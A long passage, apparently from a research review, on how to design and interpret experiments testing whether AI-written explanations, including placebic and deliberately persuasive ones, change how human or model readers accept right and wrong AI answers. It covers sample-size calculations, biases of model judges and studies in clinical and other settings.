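Some of the model's answers must be wrong, and the researcher must know which. If all are right, an explanation that makes readers accept everything will look like a perfect aid. Making half the answers wrong gives equally good estimates of how readers treat right and wrong answers. But it also makes the model much less accurate than one people would choose to use, so readers who expect a good model will accept too much. Telling every participant the share of wrong answers beforehand removes this problem, though it makes the experiment even less like ordinary use.

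Participants also need a reason to read the explanations. If they are paid a flat fee, they can finish fastest by accepting every answer unread, and the content of the explanations will then appear to make no difference. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites an experiment in which people whose pay depended on performance took longer, looked at more information and chose more accurately than people who received random rewards. However, a performance bonus must not favour either accepting or rejecting answers. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to choosing bonuses, suggests paying for accuracy when the AI is wrong as one way to discourage blind reliance. If that were the whole bonus and participants knew it, they could earn all of it by rejecting every answer. It is safer to pay equally for accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one.

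### The answer-only control

One group should see the model's answer without the explanation, because people give weight to advice even without reasons. This group should also see everything else that accompanies the explanation, such as a confidence score or a table of data. Otherwise the study will attribute the effects of those items to the explanation.

The two groups' experience should otherwise be as similar as possible. In an earlier study with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Shymanski's team found that placebic explanations did not satisfy people significantly more than no explanation. They suspected other differences between the groups' experience had obscured the result. A simple precaution is to keep the "continue" button inactive for the same time in every group, so people without an explanation don't rush ahead.

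### Placebic explanations, from the copying machine to AI

An answer-only control cannot show whether readers responded to the explanation's content or just to the presence of some text. A placebic explanation, which adds no information, is meant to separate the two. The idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some one that added nothing ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

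| Favour | Agreed, no reason | Agreed, placebic reason | Agreed, real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for big ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a habitual script when little is at stake and start to consider the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

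The evidence for this is thin. In a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the data and found that the placebic reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points across both kinds of favour, with a standard error of 11. For small favours the rise was 33 points, a difference of five people, with a standard error of 14. One of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis and ran half of the sessions. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), the psychologist Valerie Folkes did not reproduce the result, and people agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick". Neither reason is empty, so this comparison is better evidence that people listen to reasons than that empty reasons never work. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful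 and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the popular one that any "because" will do.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the method to AI. They had 30 people use a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. One placebic explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

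This apparently strong placebo effect may have been a response to a promise in the placebic text, which told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. A placebic explanation should therefore contain no claim that the control group hasn't seen.

Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger test, with 63 people in each of three groups. After each practice question about pensions, participants saw the correct ages for claiming. One group also read placebic explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". Another read useful explanations, such as that the person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. The third read none. In a test without explanations, the average error was 2.52 years after useful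 explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after placebic ones. Errors were significantly smaller after useful explanations than after placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Compared with no explanation, useful explanations significantly increased the bonuses that participants earned (p = 0.036) but did not significantly reduce their errors (p = 0.073).

The researchers also used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a chosen limit. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference cannot establish this, since the study may have been too small to detect one. The errors of the placebic group and the group without explanations were equivalent to within half a year. People were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or placebic. For ratings of how much the explanations had helped, the tests established neither a difference nor equivalence. Because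 the AI always gave the right answer, the study is about learning and cannot show whether placebic explanations make people accept wrong answers.

A badly chosen placebo can also make readers trust an answer less. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of placebo, using 14 AI models as readers to judge answers to questions about images. Generic text that would fit any question made the models very slightly more reluctant to accept answers. An explanation taken from a different question raised their rejection of right answers by 30.7 percentage points. If a study used only the second kind as a control, real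 explanations would appear highly persuasive even if they were no more persuasive than no text at all. A better control is text that restates the answer as a reason, used alongside the answer-only group.

### Texts that differ only as intended

Empty explanations tend to be short. One of Eiband and colleagues' placebic texts has 11 words in English translation, and the real explanation it replaced has 28. If readers treat length as a sign of quality, the effect of this gap can be mistaken for an effect of content. Researchers can avoid this by padding the placebic text with more restatement until it matches the real one in length and reading level. Persuasive and neutral versions of an explanation should also match in both.

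Researchers who ask a model for a "persuasive" version should also check that they got one. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write plain justifications of each answer and persuasive arguments based on 41 techniques. Three models then rated the texts for rhetoric from 1 to 5. The plain justifications averaged 1.52, and the techniques averaged between 1.84 and 2.97. Yet the persuasive arguments reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points and the plain ones by 12.7, and the techniques with more rhetoric were no more effective than those with less. Without the ratings, one might suspect that GPT-5.4 mini had ignored its instructions. However, no technique averaged even 3, so the experiment did not test very strong rhetoric.

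In a study with human readers, people other than those readers should rate the texts on the feature that the researcher meant to vary, such as how strongly the text urges acceptance. If they rate how convincing the texts are instead, their ratings measure perceived persuasiveness, and a text that fails to convince them could be mistaken for one that the model wrote badly.

### Feedback, and one explanation or several

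If readers learn after each question whether the model was right, they find out how often it errs and adjust. This feedback is useful for studying whether people eventually learn to ignore a misleading style, but it interferes with measuring how an explanation affects someone who doesn't know the answer, because later judgments depend on earlier results. It can also distort ratings. Shymanski and colleagues' participants saw their errors throughout the test before filling in the questionnaire. The larger their errors, the less satisfied they were with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39), so some may have been rating their own performance rather than the practice section.

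To measure persuasiveness, a study should show each reader only one explanation per question. Showing several together measures something different, which is why the ratings and rankings in Sharma and colleagues' experiment could disagree. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 12 people compared three explanations of the same verdict on a factual claim, neutrally labelled A, B and C so that they could not guess which method had produced each one. This is a sensible way to find out which format people prefer, but it cannot show how persuasive each explanation is, because someone who has read all three has only one belief about the verdict.

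Each participant can still see different formats on different questions. This design needs fewer people because each participant serves as their own control, but someone who has just read three empty explanations may not read the fourth. Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning each person to a single format.

### How many readers

Suppose that readers accept 55 percent of a model's wrong answers without an explanation, and a researcher wants to detect a fall to 45 percent with one. The usual formula for the number of judgments of wrong answers in each group is

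*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.55 and *p*₂ = 0.45,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) / 0.01 ≈ 389

Even if each reader judges four wrong answers, 98 readers per group are not enough, because judgments by the same reader are not independent. To correct for this, the researcher multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of wrong answers per reader and *ρ* is the correlation between judgments by the same reader. The researcher can estimate *ρ* in a pilot study. The following requirements assume that *ρ* is 0.2.

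| Wrong answers judged by each reader | Readers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 389 |
| 4 | 156 |
| 10 | 109 |
| 20 | 94 |

Asking each reader more questions soon stops helping, and tired readers may judge less accurately. On these assumptions, Palod and colleagues had about a 20 percent chance of detecting a ten-point fall, with 25 readers per group each judging four wrong answers. A study that compares four kinds of explanation with a control group needs about 220 readers per group instead of 156, because running four tests calls for a stricter significance level. It also needs some extra readers to replace those who fail attention checks.

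The researcher should also test whether the gap between how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones has widened, to rule out that readers have only become warier of every answer. If each reader also judges four right answers, detecting a ten-point widening takes roughly the same 156 readers, because a reader's general leniency affects both rates and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

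Samples of this size are achievable. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested personalised AI scenarios about policy risks against an expert's text and an interactive placebo, aimed for 300 people per group. Its researchers registered that target in advance, which makes it harder to stop collecting data as soon as a result looks significant. The target gave an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, and a fall from 55 to 45 percent is about 0.2 standard deviations. The 12 people who compared explanations side by side received £3 each for about 20 minutes. At that rate, two groups of 156 would cost £936 before bonuses and fees.

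### Language models in place of readers

Using language models as the readers is cheaper still, and much faster. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,730 judgments this way. A statistical model forecast a French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now old, turned each forecast and its SHAP values into explanations of up to 200 words. In the team's earlier research, explanations by these two models had scored 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for quality. The same two models then acted as readers in five tasks, told to answer as someone with little background in statistics.

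The no-explanation figures in the table come from judgments made with the same data but without the prose. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| 2. The same, with a placebic control added | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
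| 3. Predict how the forecast changes when the inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| 4. Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 5a. Recognise an ordinary forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| 5b. Flag a forecast based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy in the first four tasks. This does not show that they are useless, because 60 weeks leave a lot of uncertainty. In the first task, the explanation might have cut the odds of a correct answer by half or raised them by almost half. The small drop in accuracy in that task came from replies that did not follow the required format and were counted as wrong, which happened more often with explanations (38 of 240 replies) than without (13 of 120). Among the remaining replies, accuracy was 46.5 percent with explanations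 and 46.7 percent without.

The results only partly support the abstract's claims that explanations inflated confidence and that the placebic control showed the cause was the presence of text rather than its content. In the first task, average confidence was 3.33 when the models were given only the forecast and its inputs, 3.81 when they were also given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, and 3.92 when the explanation was added. The last increase was not significant (p = 0.62). Comparing 3.33 with 3.92 would therefore credit the explanation with a rise that came mostly from the SHAP values and accuracy figures. Explanations also had no significant effect on confidence in the third, fourth and fifth tasks.

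The second task is the only one in which an explanation significantly raised confidence (p = 0.0015). The placebic text, an explanation of a different week's forecast, raised average confidence to 3.90. That increase just missed significance (p = 0.051), and the result did not differ significantly from that of the real explanation (p = 0.12). The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that content was irrelevant, which would require an equivalence test. For DeepSeek-R1, content seems to have mattered, since confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the real explanation but only to 3.71 with the placebic one. GPT-4o's confidence stayed at 4.00 with the real explanation and rose to 4.09 with the placebic one.

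In the fifth task, which gave the clearest result, the researchers replaced recent consumption figures with implausible ones, such as very low use in winter. The models flagged half as many of the resulting forecasts when they had an explanation. Almost all of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55.0 percent without an explanation and 29.2 percent with one, because GPT-4o flagged only 5.0 percent even without one. The explanations mainly made the models more willing to approve any forecast. The models also called more of the ordinary forecasts reliable, so their ability to tell the two kinds apart hardly changed (*d′* was about 1.1 with and without explanations).

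Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the explanations made anomalous inputs sound sensible. The explanations may also have increased the models' trust more directly, because the prompt told the writers to state how much confidence the forecast deserved. The published example, for an ordinary week, includes the advice "You can reasonably trust the prediction", although that forecast was off by 15.7 percent.

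### What model readers can say about people

Lukassen and colleagues call their results only analogues of human behaviour. They think people would probably do worse because fluent text sways them more easily, but this is a guess, and the effect could be smaller because people often skip explanations altogether.

A bigger difficulty is that models differ widely. On average, the 14 judges of Cai and colleagues rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7 percent with a plain one. They also rejected fewer right answers, so they became more accepting, like the models in the electricity study, but were not clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet with explanations, rejections of wrong answers fell from 66.7 to 27.1 percent for the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, and rose from 28.1 to 38.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. A researcher who had picked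 Luna to stand in for people would have concluded that explanations help readers catch errors. Asking one model thousands of times doesn't solve this, because the judgments still come from a single reader, which means that Lukassen and colleagues had two readers.

Telling a model whom to imitate does not help much either. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on using models to improve the design of experiments, cites a test in which different models gave significantly different answers when given the same description of a person. Only one model's answers matched the simple expectation that the wording of a choice affects economists less than laypeople.

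Model judges have other known biases, and several concern the very features that explanations vary in:

- **Length.** Most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer responses, though Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models which read images are even more sensitive to length than to the order of the options.
- **Self-preference.** Models tend to favour text that they wrote themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this is hard to measure, because a model's own text may really be better.
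- **Surface signs of authority.** Fake references and rich formatting sway model judges, according to earlier research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). They sway human judges as well, so here a model may be a fair stand-in.

Randomizing the order of explanations and matching their length reduce some of these biases. Lukassen and colleagues had two models each judge their own explanations and the other's, which they say cancels self-preference. This design let them measure self-preference, and they found no significant sign of it. But half of the judgments with explanations came from a model reading its own text, so any self-preference would remain when those judgments are compared with judgments made without an explanation.

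Models are fast and cheap, which makes them very useful before the main experiment. They can find ambiguous questions, check that two versions of a text differ as intended, and try out many designs in an afternoon. When the real readers are models, as in the automatic grading of other models' answers, their judgments are also direct evidence. For claims about people, model judges are a poor substitute for human readers, because recruiting a few hundred people costs little. A researcher who needs more judgments than they can provide can first run the same conditions on people and models, then use models for the rest only if the explanations change both groups' decisions by similar amounts. Similar quality ratings would not be enough, because Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models agreed with people about the broad qualities of explanations but were less reliable at checking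 numbers, which a reader may need to do to notice that an explanation is wrong.

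## Whether persuasive explanations lead people to better decisions

Explanations usually make people follow a model more often, which improves their decisions only if the model is right often enough. On a question with two possible answers, suppose the model is right with probability *p*. If an explanation raises acceptance of its right answers by *a* percentage points and of its wrong answers by *b*, then

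change in accuracy = *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

If the model is right 80 percent of the time and the explanation makes readers accept both correct and wrong answers ten percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, although they are no better at spotting errors. If the model is right only half of the time, the same explanation doesn't change their accuracy. An explanation that helps readers judge the answers would lead them to accept more correct answers without accepting more wrong ones.

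### More persuasive explanations

Marusich and colleagues tested whether making an explanation more persuasive changes people's decisions. Half of their 320 participants predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a short table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70 percent of cases. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation. The rest saw one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. For the extreme version, the researchers asked GPT-4o for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style", and it described one woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

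The researchers preregistered their predictions that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance on the AI, lower accuracy and make people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. The results supported none of the three. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), and neither did the match between confidence and accuracy. Reliance did differ (p = 0.03), but it was highest with neutral explanations, the only kind that increased it significantly compared with showing the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The effect of the persuasive explanations was not significant (p < 0.09), and the extreme ones had a smaller effect.

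The neutral explanations were therefore the most persuasive of the three, even though the other two were more rhetorical. Whether there was an explanation seems to have mattered more than how forcefully it was worded, as it did for the AI judges in the study by Cai and colleagues. But Marusich and colleagues had no placebic control, so the neutral explanations may have worked through their content or merely by being there. The explanations also appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once the text was complete, so those who saw one had to spend longer on each case.

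The flat accuracy rules out large effects, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain or loss of two points. With a model that is right 70 percent of the time, a five-point rise in reliance on all its predictions, right or wrong, would raise accuracy by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. Each group had 80 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 3.5 points even if people's accuracy varied little more than chance alone would produce.

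Three further results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not registered:

- Explanations seemed to raise reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so people with explanations were less discerning than those who saw the prediction alone.
- People took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, though their times varied a great deal.
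- Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy with the two persuasive styles (37 of 160) than with the neutral explanation or none (49 of 160), a difference that chance could explain.

The first of these would matter most if it held up, because it would mean that explanations reduced discrimination. GPT-4o is an old model, but the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found similar differences in wording between the three styles.

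### Longer explanations and more confidence

An explanation can also affect people's confidence without affecting their choices. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations in experiments with 179 people, who estimated the chance that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident with short ones, and least confident with the nine-word version.

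The longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference.

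However, the design may understate how much long explanations can help. The researchers had the models write "I am sure" or "I am not sure" regardless of how likely the answer was to be correct, and long explanations often gave further reasons for the stated doubt. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.59, equivalent to a *d′* of roughly 0.3, which is still poor.

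On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves. They chose the model's answer in 82 percent of cases, and their accuracy was almost the same as the model's (51 percent for participants and 52 for the model with GPT-3.5, and 45 and 47 with PaLM 2). When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the model even when they had reason to doubt it.

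Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of the explanation within each decision. They gave 27 students visual puzzles that asked them to find the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was either text by a language model or a heat map of the image.

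| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved the students' accuracy, and the explanation raised their confidence. The group was small, but each student served as their own control, and both changes were statistically significant.

### Following right and wrong answers

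In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations on 308 people. Each participant answered eight hard questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of a pilot group had answered each question correctly. Participants had help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong on four of the eight. Some of Theta's answers also included links to sources, and the figures below exclude those answers.

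| | Right answer alone | Right answer explained | Wrong answer alone | Wrong answer explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who gave Theta's answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in their own answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |

Participants rated Theta's justifications for its wrong and right answers almost equally (5.51 and 5.52), so these ratings could not help them decide which answers to accept. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. In these figures, however, acceptance rose by 11 points for right answers and by less than 5 for wrong ones, so overall accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5 to 47.7 percent.

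Even without explanations, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. When most people hold a mistaken belief, a wrong answer from Theta agrees with it. Explanations may have persuaded some participants to give up such beliefs, making their judgments more accurate. But each percentage comes from about 308 judgments, so the difference between the two increases has a margin of error of about nine points. The explanations may have increased acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, or may not have affected acceptance of wrong answers at all.

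In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a model's answers to factual questions with step-by-step rationales. They kept the answer the same but put a deliberate error in some rationales and ended some with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt. People accepted 94 percent of answers with a correct rationale and 86 percent with a flawed one. They accepted 96 percent when the rationale ended with certainty and 84 percent when it ended with doubt, although the rationales were otherwise comparable. The added sentence therefore changed acceptance at least as much as an error in the reasoning did.

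Readers did respond to the quality of the reasons, but this did not necessarily improve their decisions. In the published example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed rationale begins by placing Miami in California. Someone who rejects the answer because of that error is wrong to reject it, even though the error is real. If the other answers were also right, as the description of the materials suggests, the eight-point difference consists of right answers that people rejected because of bad reasons. The experiment shows that people notice some flaws in explanations, but it cannot show whether this helps them catch wrong answers.

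### Laypeople and physicians

*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, August 2026) reported that explanations easily swayed laypeople but not doctors. It covered a study in *Nature Medicine* that had first appeared as a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In the study's first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They were right 69.7 percent of the time alone and 75.8 percent with help from an AI that classified 10 of every 12 images correctly. All participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence level, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images.

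| Participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people readier to follow it. Compared with a bare prediction, GPT-4V's explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. By the formula above, the explanation improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58 percent of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). This AI was right 83 percent of the time, so the explanation helped laypeople on average. Equally fluent explanations from an AI below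 the 58 percent threshold would have left them less accurate than a bare prediction. Average accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equal, but a missed melanoma is far worse than a false alarm, and most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles.

The losses are larger than the gains partly because participants started with more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Suppose that, working alone, they were right about 70 percent of the time, both on images the AI got right and on those it got wrong. A right prediction could then correct at most 30 judgments in 100, while a wrong one could spoil 70. On that assumption, GPT-4V's explanation corrected about 45 percent of the judgments it could have corrected and spoiled 30 percent of those it could have spoiled, compared with 29 and 21 percent for the bare prediction. So these figures are no evidence that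 the explanations made people worse at telling when the AI was right.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. On their own, they gave the correct first diagnosis in 11.5 percent of cases, and the AI's help raised this by more than 20 percentage points. Its wrong predictions hardly lowered accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that physicians resist bad advice. But these physicians had little accuracy to lose, because they were rarely right without the AI. If a wrong prediction led a physician to replace one wrong diagnosis with another, the AI would have misled them without lowering accuracy. The two experiments are therefore poor evidence that physicians are harder to persuade than laypeople.

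A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more useful. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. However, the researchers also called people "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. That definition also covers someone who ignored the AI but could not recognise those diseases.

GPT-4V's explanations did not make physicians more accurate than a prediction alone did. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the explanations and by 25.8 points with only a prediction, but the difference was not significant. However, physicians' confidence correlated much more strongly with their accuracy when they had the explanations (0.49) than when they worked alone (0.08).

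Other studies suggest that medical training does not reliably protect people from being misled by AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, which found that a biased AI could mislead them even when it explained its decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly alone and 82.6 percent with a language model. When they disagreed with the model, they adopted its right answers 77 percent of the time if it cited a source that supported its answer, and 34 percent of the time without one. But they also gave up their own right answers for its wrong ones 65 percent of the time with a supporting source, and 8 percent of the time without one. The physicians themselves judged whether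 a source supported the answer, so some may have seen support because the model had already persuaded them.

These findings fit the summary of clinical research in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026). According to that paper, almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give an AI's advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

### Whether the reader can check the answer

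Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people and an AI achieve complementary performance, meaning that they do better together than either does alone. The teams achieved it in tasks that included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering logic questions. But they also achieved it when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations did not account for the improvement. The paper is also a standard reference for the finding that explanations make people accept an AI's advice even when it is wrong.

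Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it helps the reader check whether the answer is correct. Their main example is a maze in which an AI says whether there is a way through. If the AI just says "yes", a person can only trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can quickly check whether the path crosses a wall. She can then accept the answers that pass the check and spend her effort on the rest, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

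Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. As with those problems, a correct path proves that the maze has a way through, but a path that hits a wall does not prove that there is none.

Most explanations, unlike the path, do not let the reader check the answer. A list of the facts that most influenced a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend shows how the AI reached the prediction, but not whether it is correct. If the list matches what the reader already believes, it may only reassure her. For this reason, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to judging a single answer, though it may matter for finding faults in the model. The two latitudes pass their test for a reader who can look them up in an atlas, but the argument about New York's cold winters fails it, however faithful it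 is.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification and the team did not achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the team achieved complementary performance. In the remaining three, which include Bansal's two tasks, the team achieved it without verification, but people did as well without the explanations. The theory appears to fit all 29 tests, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. They also accept that verification is a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgment in borderline cases.

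The newer experiments are a fairer test of the idea that explanations improve decisions when they let people verify the answer, because they came after it was proposed. Several fit it well. Marusich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy when people predicted whether a student would pass, which nobody can verify from a table of facts. Steyvers and colleagues used exam questions whose answers an expert could check, but their participants mostly could not, so whether an explanation allows verification depends on the reader as well as the text. For example, if an explanation says a mole has an "irregular border", a dermatologist knows where to look, while a layperson may see irregularity because the text has just mentioned it.

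Some of Theta's explanations also support the theory. When Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, its explanation gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, from which a reader can see that the share is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and participants accepted those answers less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. Three questions is a small sample, and because the researchers did not plant the contradictions, those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

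### When explanations improved decisions

The strongest evidence that a language model's explanations can help comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Eighty students, in groups of 20, answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly. "Recovered" means that students rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

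| Students saw | Right answers accepted | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Greater willingness to agree cannot explain the corrections. These students were the only group to beat the 60 percent that ChatGPT-5 scored alone. The explanations that helped them also received the highest average ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, although the difference in trust was not significant.

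The 24-point gain in accuracy is too large to be due to chance, even with small groups. The gain in recovery is less certain, because it rests on 80 judgments per group and has a margin of error of at least 15 points. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error. Because no group worked without the AI, the experiment cannot strictly establish complementary performance.

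A natural explanation for the result is that students could verify the arguments, since an LSAT question contains everything needed to check each step. But Fok and Weld had classified written rationales for logic questions as not allowing verification, based on Bansal's experiment. The expert explanations in the LSAT experiment came from Bansal's experiment and helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. Perhaps ChatGPT-5 laid out its steps so that students could check them and the experts did not, but nobody has tested this.

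The results on visual puzzles are harder to explain with the theory. In a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 100 students saw puzzles like the earlier ones, with the AI again right on six out of ten. A language model's explanation stated a rule that anyone can check against the picture, such as how the shapes change along each row. Yet accuracy was no better with explanations than with the bare answer, and students recovered from only 16.2 percent of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any format (though the differences between formats were not quite significant). Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a verbal description back into shapes takes too much effort. Fok and Weld could reply that explanations help only when they are quick to check. But if researchers judge the ease of checking from the results, the theory can fit any outcome. They could avoid this by timing how long a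 separate group takes to check each explanation and using those times to predict which explanations will help.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* provides more modest support. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's predictions alone and with both predictions and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless lesions they classified correctly, was 79.9 percent without explanations and 82.7 percent with them (p = 0.013). Only 34 of the dermatologists did better with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The explanations were meant for readers trained to check them, but they were not free prose from a language model.

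## Whether a persuasive text changes beliefs when it is false

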